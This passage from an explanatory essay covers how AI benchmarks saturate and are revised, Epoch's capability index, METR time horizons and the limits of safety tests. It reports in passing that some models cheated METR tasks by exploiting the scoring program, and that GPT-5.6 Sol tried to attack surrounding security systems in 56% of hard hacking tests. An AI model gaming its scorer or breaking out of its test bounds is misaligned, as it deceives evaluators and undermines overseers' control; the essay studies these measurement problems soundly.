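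Chollet partly accepted OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. An earlier test gives good reason to exclude custom-built harnesses. In it, a hand-crafted one helped Anthropic's Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

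ARC Prize therefore used two harnesses when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best scores, published on the same day, as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

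Both scores can be accurate, because the harnesses test different things. With the Standard harness, deciding what to write down is part of the task, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage that. The Provider Adapter is closer to how a customer would use the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses, and TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

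Scores have risen further since. The latest figures come from a short news article by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so they are less secure than the ones ARC Prize published itself:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
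| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3 by about 20 points with the Standard harness and by 2.5 points with the Provider Adapter. So the benchmark could still separate the leading models with the Standard harness, but it was close to worn out with the Provider Adapter.

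Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas. That would be another change of construct. The Foundation says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that gap will move as AI improves. A new version will nearly always start with low scores because its makers look for tasks that current models can't do, so a low score at launch is weak evidence about how far AI is from general intelligence.

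### Reasons to keep revising

The simplest reason to replace a benchmark is that models have exceeded the range it can measure, as the heat of Wedgwood's kilns exceeded the range of mercury thermometers. If five models all score between 98% and 99%, the test can't help anyone choose among them or show how far their abilities extend beyond its hardest items.

Items can also leak into training data, and a new version has items that no model has seen. Knowing a test's format can be enough to raise scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus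 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

Deliberate practice of this sort is an example of Goodhart's law about measures that become targets. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tended to break down once the authorities used it to control the economy. Suppose a developer can raise a model's coding score by one point a month by making it better at programming in general, or by three points a month by training it on tasks in the benchmark's style. Before anyone cares about the benchmark, developers have no reason to train for it, so a higher score usually means the model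 is better at programming. Once customers choose models by the score, developers favor the faster method, and the score becomes a less reliable measure of programming ability. A benchmark can stop being a good measure in this way long before scores approach the maximum.

Practicing for a test can be useful, which is consistent with Goodhart's law. If the test closely resembles the work, training for the test also prepares a model for the work. A benchmark made of real customer requests would therefore be less harmful as a target than one made of puzzles that nobody needs solved.

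People also learn about the construct by using a test. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This gives test designers reason to rely less on efficiency to separate people from machines, and to look for tasks whose workings are hard to figure out. This is close to what Chang calls self-correction, since people used the instrument to find a fault in the assumptions behind it.

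### Broken series and moved goalposts

Revising a benchmark can destroy the record of scores that made it useful. The Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, changed in October 2026 to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, calls this the most radical change since the index began and says that Chinese open models dropped by tens of percent overnight. Scores for leading American models also changed. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 on version 4.3. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that on version 5, Astra is two points behind the leader's 59 and Fable is ten behind, which puts them at 57 and 49. A plot of these scores without version labels would make it look as if Astra had improved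 and Fable had got worse.

The new index may well be better, but people tracking how fast AI improves need a fixed measure more than a perfect one, just as a doctor can follow a patient's weight on a scale that always reads two kilograms too high.

Critics also accuse benchmark makers of moving the goalposts, because whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, somebody says the test didn't measure intelligence after all. Saying so only after the pass is unfair to the machine's developers, and it would make the claim that AI lacks intelligence impossible to refute. ARC Prize has a reasonable defense, because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. It would be even better to say in advance what a high score does prove.

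People keep updating dynamic benchmarks as models improve. Dynabench, for example, asks people to write items that fool the current model. Developers can train on those items, and people then look for new ways to fool the improved model. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt modelled this process mathematically and proved that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Roughly, the items from each round show where the latest model fails and little else, so fixing those failures need not make the model more accurate overall. Disagreement among the people who label the items makes the problem worse. A more elaborate scheme, in which whole sequences of rounds feed into further rounds, guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

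The theorem shows that stalling can happen, but not how often. It also applies only to benchmarks renewed by collecting problems that the latest model gets wrong. The organizers of an annual mathematics competition write new problems without testing them on the latest model, so the problems aren't concentrated on one model's weaknesses. ARC-AGI is in between, because its designers look for kinds of task that are hard for AI but don't write each puzzle to defeat a particular model.

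### Are benchmarks doomed?

New benchmarks are becoming expensive. ARC Prize tested about 500 people to measure how well humans play its games and paid them $115 a session, or about $57,500 before bonuses if each person came once. On an Epoch AI podcast, the host, Anson, asks two colleagues whether benchmarks are doomed, and says that building one can now cost millions of dollars and that most saturate within months.

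Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks the opposite and calls this close to a golden age, because there is more to find out about more capable models. He points to GPQA, a science benchmark released in late 2023, whose makers paid experts to check one another's questions. In his view it lasted about two years, even though a new type of model, trained to reason at length before answering, arrived during that time. He suggests comparing spending on benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, which is also growing. He would consider even a benchmark that was saturated on release useful, because it would show that models can do those tasks.

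Time may constrain benchmark builders more than money does. If a benchmark takes six months to build, models may master it before it comes out. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch, had this problem with MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Models saturated many of the early tasks before he finished the benchmark. He had planned for this by choosing a kind of task that he can make harder almost without limit. The programs range from simple utilities to ones of about 100,000 lines, and he could add some of the largest programs ever written. Burnham recommends starting with a few hard items as a trial and abandoning the project if models solve them.

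The two disagree more about what a high score means. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed. He suspects that benchmarks systematically leave out something about real work, even when their makers try to include it. Burnham replies that people expected too much from self-contained science questions. Both views give a reason to revise benchmarks. Adamczewski thinks makers learn from each disappointment what to include next time, while Burnham would rather build the next benchmark from tasks that people already want done, such as unsolved mathematics problems.

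Neither of them answers the objection about broken records, and more spending could make the problem worse. If companies pay for a stream of new benchmarks that each last six months, people will always have an unsaturated test but may have none that covers more than a few generations of models.

### Revising without losing the record

The easiest precaution is a version number. Epoch published its corrected FrontierMath problems as version 2, so readers can tell which scores come from the faulty set. Scores should also be labeled with the harness used, and ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately. A score without these details can't safely be plotted with other scores.

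Version labels prevent false comparisons, but a valid comparison requires running the same models on both versions. Suppose last year's best model scored 70% on version 1 and this year's best model scores 55% on version 2. If last year's model gets 30% on version 2, the new model is 25 points ahead. Running new models on the old version also helps. ARC Prize still does this, so people could see that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on a newer version, had nearly mastered the earlier puzzles.

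Rerunning old models gets harder with time because developers withdraw them. It can also be expensive. At ARC-AGI-3's prices, rerunning ten models could cost more than $250,000. It helps to store every model's answers, so that if a benchmark's makers later find an error in the answer key, they can regrade those answers without rerunning the models. Adding new items would still require rerunning the old models, since they never answered those items.

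Keeping some old items in the new version partly solves this problem. Educational testers have done this for decades and call the shared items anchor items. Suppose there are 100 anchor items, and the old model's stored answers are correct on 64 of them. If the new model gets 88 right, evaluators can compare the two models without rerunning the old one. But anchor items have been public or in use the longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. A new model that does much better on them than on fresh items of similar difficulty may have seen them in training. Keeping the anchor items secret reduces this risk, though a model's developer may still see them when evaluators send them through the developer's servers. Statisticians can also use shared models or items to put several benchmarks on one scale, but this requires further assumptions.

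Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a test. This prevents anyone from retiring a test just because they dislike the latest result. The rule has to be specific, as their own index shows. "Retire the benchmark when the top models are indistinguishable" would keep or remove the 400-item example depending on how many items one counts. A usable rule would state how many models to compare, how to calculate the uncertainty, which harness to use, and perhaps how many months in a row the condition must hold.

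The rule should also say which use the benchmark is being retired from. Saturation among the best models matters to people choosing between those models, but it may not matter to someone who builds small ones. The best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. A model with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, so the benchmark can still track progress on models of that size. A company could also keep an old test as a minimum requirement, and investigate if a new model fails items that its predecessors passed.

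## Statistical models of a common capability scale

Old benchmarks are also useful for comparing models from different years. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one can link models tested on only one of them, and with enough links statisticians can put them all on a single scale. Such a scale might also help answer whether dozens of imperfect tests all approximate the same property.

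Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that any one mathematics benchmark may have wrong answer keys or leaked items, but many separate measurements should give a better estimate of mathematical reasoning than one. If 25 benchmarks each have a typical error of 5 points, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is 5/√25, or 1 point. But if practice with multiple-choice questions adds 3 points to a model's score on every benchmark, its average will be about 3 points too high, and adding more tests of the same kind won't reduce that error.

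### How Epoch joins 41 benchmarks

A plain average also requires every model to take every test. Educational testers, whose students often sit different exams, get around this with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the theory to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

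p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the score Epoch expects a model to get on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula gives a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0% to 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the same rise takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability.

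To get from a score to a capability, we turn the formula around:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130, and both it and a new test have a slope of 0.2. An early model takes only the old test and scores 50%, so its capability is 130. A later model scores 88% on the old test, which puts its capability at 140. It scores 27% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must be 145. A third model takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 150. That is 20 points above the first model, although the two models never took the same test.

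Epoch doesn't know any of these values beforehand, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, there are 41 benchmarks. A model is included only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about its capability. Epoch reports each result with a 90% interval. It fixes the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30°C isn't 50% hotter than 20°C.

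Epoch's main argument for the index is that single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show progress over several years. Epoch compares a model's capability to a chess player's Elo rating, which lets people compare players who have never played each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations. For any ECI value, Epoch publishes the score it expects on each benchmark, so a new model's results can prove these predictions wrong.

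### One number or one property?

The index can summarize much of what benchmarks measure in a single number because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If coding scores were unrelated to scores on science questions, no single number could predict both.

Correlations between benchmark scores don't show that one ability causes the scores. Model size could link the scores, as age links schoolchildren's height and vocabulary. Kearns argues that when researchers apply psychologists' methods for analyzing human test scores to language models, the main factor they find is largely a stand-in for model size. The scores would be correlated whether larger models remember facts and follow instructions better for separate reasons or because they have more of some general ability that helps with both.

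A single number also cannot show how two models with the same overall value may differ in their strengths. Anthropic's Claude models tend to differ from others in a consistent way. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A single scale works even less well if it includes people, because some puzzles are trivial for people and hard for models, so their estimated difficulty would depend on which group was used to fit the scale.

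### The curve sets the size of the steps

Even if all models do lie on one line, it's a further question how far apart they are. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Under the logistic curve, the second model is 1 unit ahead of the first and the third is 2 units ahead of the second. The second step is therefore twice as large as the first. But nobody measured these distances. They come from the choice of curve, and statisticians have others, such as the complementary log-log curve

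p = 1 − e^(−e^x)

where x is the distance between capability and difficulty, apart from a constant shift. This curve leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly, so a score of 88% takes less extra capability than the logistic curve would require. Its mirror image, the log-log curve, does the opposite. The same three scores give these steps:

| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second step compared with first |
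| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 times |
| Normal (probit) | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 times |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 times |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |

The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across them. All four curves give the same order of models, but the second improvement ranges from a little larger than the first to nearly three times as large, depending on the curve.

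More data can help to choose between these curves only if we assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, we could replace each ECI value C with 2^((C − 130)/10). Models at 130, 140 and 150 would move to 1, 2 and 4, so the two equal steps between them would become unequal. If we then redrew each benchmark's curve to fit the new values, every predicted score would stay the same, so no benchmark result could favor one scale over the other.

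Epoch rules out the second scale by requiring all the curves to be logistic and to differ only in position and slope. This keeps the formula simple, and some philosophers justify the choice of a temperature scale on the same grounds. But it isn't obvious why the curves relating score to capability should have the same shape for chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks. Plots of scores against the ECI look more S-shaped for some benchmarks than for others, and they often have too few points to rule out different curves.

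Another reasonable choice of curve would change the gaps between particular models and perhaps swap some close neighbors, but newer models would probably still be far ahead of old ones. ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. This supports using the index to order models, but it gives less support for the distances between them, because ranks contain no information about distance.

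### When test makers aim at current models

Distances between scores matter most to people who want to know whether AI progress is speeding up. According to Epoch, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't reason this way have improved by 6 points a year.

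Benchmark makers choose tasks that separate current models, and this could exaggerate the difference. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problem solving, which these models are especially good at. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones, on average. If "general capability" came to mean something closer to multi-step reasoning, reasoning models would have gained points faster even if their other abilities had improved no faster than before.

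Item response theory can partly distinguish improvements in models from changes in the tests, because old and new models have some benchmarks in common. But this relies on the assumption about curve shapes. Epoch also found an acceleration similar to the index's in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, though not in WeirdML. The first two rely heavily on multi-step tasks, so they could have the same bias. Refitting the index to benchmarks from before 2024 would be a useful check, but many of those are too saturated to distinguish between recent models.

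A more recent claim depends even more on the scale having equal steps. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the study's conclusion that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. That conclusion draws partly on ECI values, including those of unreleased models. If recent ECI points each represented half as much ability as earlier ones, the same values would show steady progress.

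Other evidence could settle the matter, such as how long researchers take to complete particular projects with and without AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw that evidence, but without it readers can't judge how far the conclusion depends on the index.

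### Measuring in human hours

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR wanted a unit that people already understand, so it uses the time a person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

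Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the 228 tasks METR was using by early 2026. Typically about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Models then attempt the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR's original method fits a logistic curve for each model,

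ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b describe the model. At a 50% chance the left side is 0, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. This is the same kind of curve Epoch uses, except that the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty.

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over the roughly 3.4 doublings between those lengths, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. A company that needs the model to succeed four times out of five therefore can't rely on it for a task of an hour or two.

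METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The ECI rises in a straight line instead, but the underlying results are similar. Solving another 6% of METR's tasks roughly doubles a model's horizon. If models solve another 6% of the tasks every six months, the score rises in a straight line while the horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8.

If new models stopped solving longer tasks, METR's logistic formula would show horizons leveling off. *How to game the METR plot* therefore goes too far when it argues that assuming a logistic curve almost guarantees that a new model that solves one more task will continue the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that release dates play no part in the fitting, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

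Time horizons don't show how much ability each doubling represents. METR now estimates the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. More plausibly, the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so a task slightly beyond someone's ability takes them many times as long. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons.

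### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which models had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve rose in close to a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task was therefore hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

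To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models were more accurate than METR-style straight lines on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

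The flat stretch is a more robust finding than most claims about distances, because tasks that are equally hard for AI stay equally hard however we stretch the difficulty scale. The steepness of the curve elsewhere still depends partly on the logistic assumption. Longer tasks could also contain undiscovered flat stretches, so a trend in horizons up to 16 hours is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach 100 hours.

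### Corrections and redefinitions

METR has revised its time horizons several times. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. In March METR fixed a problem in its statistical modeling. The fix lowered recent values by up to 20% and brought Opus 4.5 down to 293 minutes.

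The next difficulty was cheating, in which a model passes a task by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work. METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. If METR counts the run as a success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out avoids both problems, but the remaining tasks may be a poor sample because models may cheat mostly on hard tasks.

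| Change | Effect | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger set of tasks, January 2026 | Opus 4.5 rises from 289 to 320 minutes | Partly a new definition, because the tasks differ |
| Modeling fix, March 2026 | Recent values fall by up to 20% | Correction |
| Different rules for cheating | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Definition of success |
| Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve | Largest changes for horizons of 2 to 15 minutes | Better estimate of the same quantity |
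| Longer and more open-ended tasks, November 2026 | Extends the range and kind of work | New definition |

The March fix and the flexible curve are corrections because they leave the tasks, the human times and the rule for success unchanged. With those fixed, the horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has a definite value, so estimates of it can be more or less accurate. Better predictions for tasks left out of the fitting are good evidence that an estimate is more accurate. Such a check could not show that 11.3 hours is more accurate than 71 hours, because the two figures measure different things.

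Even a correct method can give a very uncertain answer when a model solves nearly all the tasks. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to set an upper limit. David Rein of METR urged people to take the organization's warnings about noise literally.

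METR has responded by adding harder tasks. Its latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for both coding and judgment would hide these weaknesses.

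### Does human time predict success at work?

The time humans take to complete a task may be a good measure of difficulty for METR's coding tasks but a poor one for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found human time was only weakly related to AI success on tasks about videos and on a broad range of economically relevant work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses evidence from the company's own research to estimate that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, which task length alone does not show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

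These success rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Even by the strictest of METR's three counts, GPT-5.6 Sol should complete half of 11-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents still completed just under half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam concludes from such comparisons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's horizons or the ECI greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

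Naam's argument is strong against using horizons to forecast what AI can do in an office or laboratory, but weaker against using them to track improvement, because OpenAI's success rates also rose sharply. OpenAI's and METR's figures may also not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated how long people would take to do work it needed done, while METR timed engineers on most of its tasks.

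### Testing for abilities behind the scores

A common scale would be more convincing if it could predict results that played no part in building it. Kearns tried this with scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for language models. He used subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks, and compared three kinds of statistical model:

- **Latent factor models**, which come from psychology, explain the correlations between scores by a few hidden abilities, plus measurement error. They leave out the size of the language model.
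- **Observational scaling laws**, which come from computer science, compress the scores into a few numbers and use these to predict results on other tasks. They don't allow for measurement error.
- **Kearns's structured capabilities model** has size influence the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with room for measurement error.

The structured model removed the dominant factor that had mostly reflected size. It fitted the scores better than the factor models when Kearns accounted for each one's simplicity, and it predicted results on subtasks not used to fit it more accurately than the scaling-law models. This is evidence that the abilities it identifies reflect more than size. But those subtasks came from the same collection as the others, so the test doesn't show whether the abilities would predict performance on very different tasks. The method also requires each AI model's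 size, which the leading companies usually keep secret.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start by describing what each test item requires, rather than working back from scores to abilities as Kearns does. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and understanding other people's minds. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was out of the room may get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

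A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the items and worked out the highest level of demand each could usually meet on each scale. Suppose a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail, because the item requires level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. Unlike an ECI value, these levels don't depend on which other models are tested.

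The ratings also revealed problems with existing benchmarks. Many required abilities their makers hadn't meant to test, or lacked items at some levels of the intended ability. Some items were hard only because they combined many easy questions. For example, if an item consists of ten simple additions that must all be right, a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such items, assuming its errors are independent.

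For the main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer each item correctly. It did better than programs that worked directly from the text of the question, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen in training. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, gives the same forecast for the easiest problem and the hardest.

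Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks is stronger evidence for an underlying property than a correlation between familiar ones. But a program can predict well from levels that are merely in the right order, so good predictions don't show that the steps on a scale are equal. They also don't support a single general capability, because they use many separate demands. The rubrics might also work by picking out features that happen to accompany difficulty. A stricter test would be to train a model in a way meant to raise just one ability, and see whether it starts to pass items that demanded more of that ability than it had before training. If it did, that would be direct evidence that differences in the ability cause differences in the scores, which the correspondence account requires for validity.

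## Safety tests and the decisions that rest on them

A scale that predicts which tasks a model can do would also help predict which dangerous tasks it can do. But evaluators who test for safety usually hope for a negative result, such as no help with a weapon or no attempt to deceive a supervisor. Companies and governments base some of their most serious decisions on negative results, which are harder to interpret than positive ones.

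### What a clean result leaves open

Some safety tests check for a dangerous capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and others check for harmful behavior, such as lying. A model that breaks into a test server can break into others like it. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or a confusing prompt. Similarly, a model that lies in a test lies in at least some conditions, but one that tells no lies there may still lie in other conditions.

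A model can pass many safety tests and still cause harm in rare cases. If it behaves harmfully in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all find no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. So after 300 tests that find no harm, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 harmful replies in a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests randomly sample real use, which safety tests rarely do.

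OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result shows that it behaves this way under those conditions. Astra's result is good evidence that it behaves better than Sol on this test, but weaker evidence that it would stay within bounds elsewhere.

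A failure can be very informative if the test is easier than the real task. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the sections of code that contain a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws without it. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because real attackers don't get such hints. Evaluators therefore need a test that is easier than the real task to rule out a danger, and a realistic test to establish one.

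Safety also differs from capability because a model with a higher capability score can be more or less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-2. GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows more, but people may judge it less safe because it could produce weapon designs that GPT-2 can't. The knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm.

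### Safety scores that track capability

Greater capability can make a model safer or more dangerous, so a safety benchmark may mostly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked many popular safety benchmarks for this in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its score rise on a "truthfulness" benchmark, and advertise the result as safety research.

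They first gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, put them on a common scale, and combined them into a weighted sum, with weights that made the sum vary as much as possible between models. For 26 chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of results. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

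ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. These were some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
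| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in story games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks ranked models much as another capability test would have. The negative correlations mean the more capable models of the time tended to behave worse.

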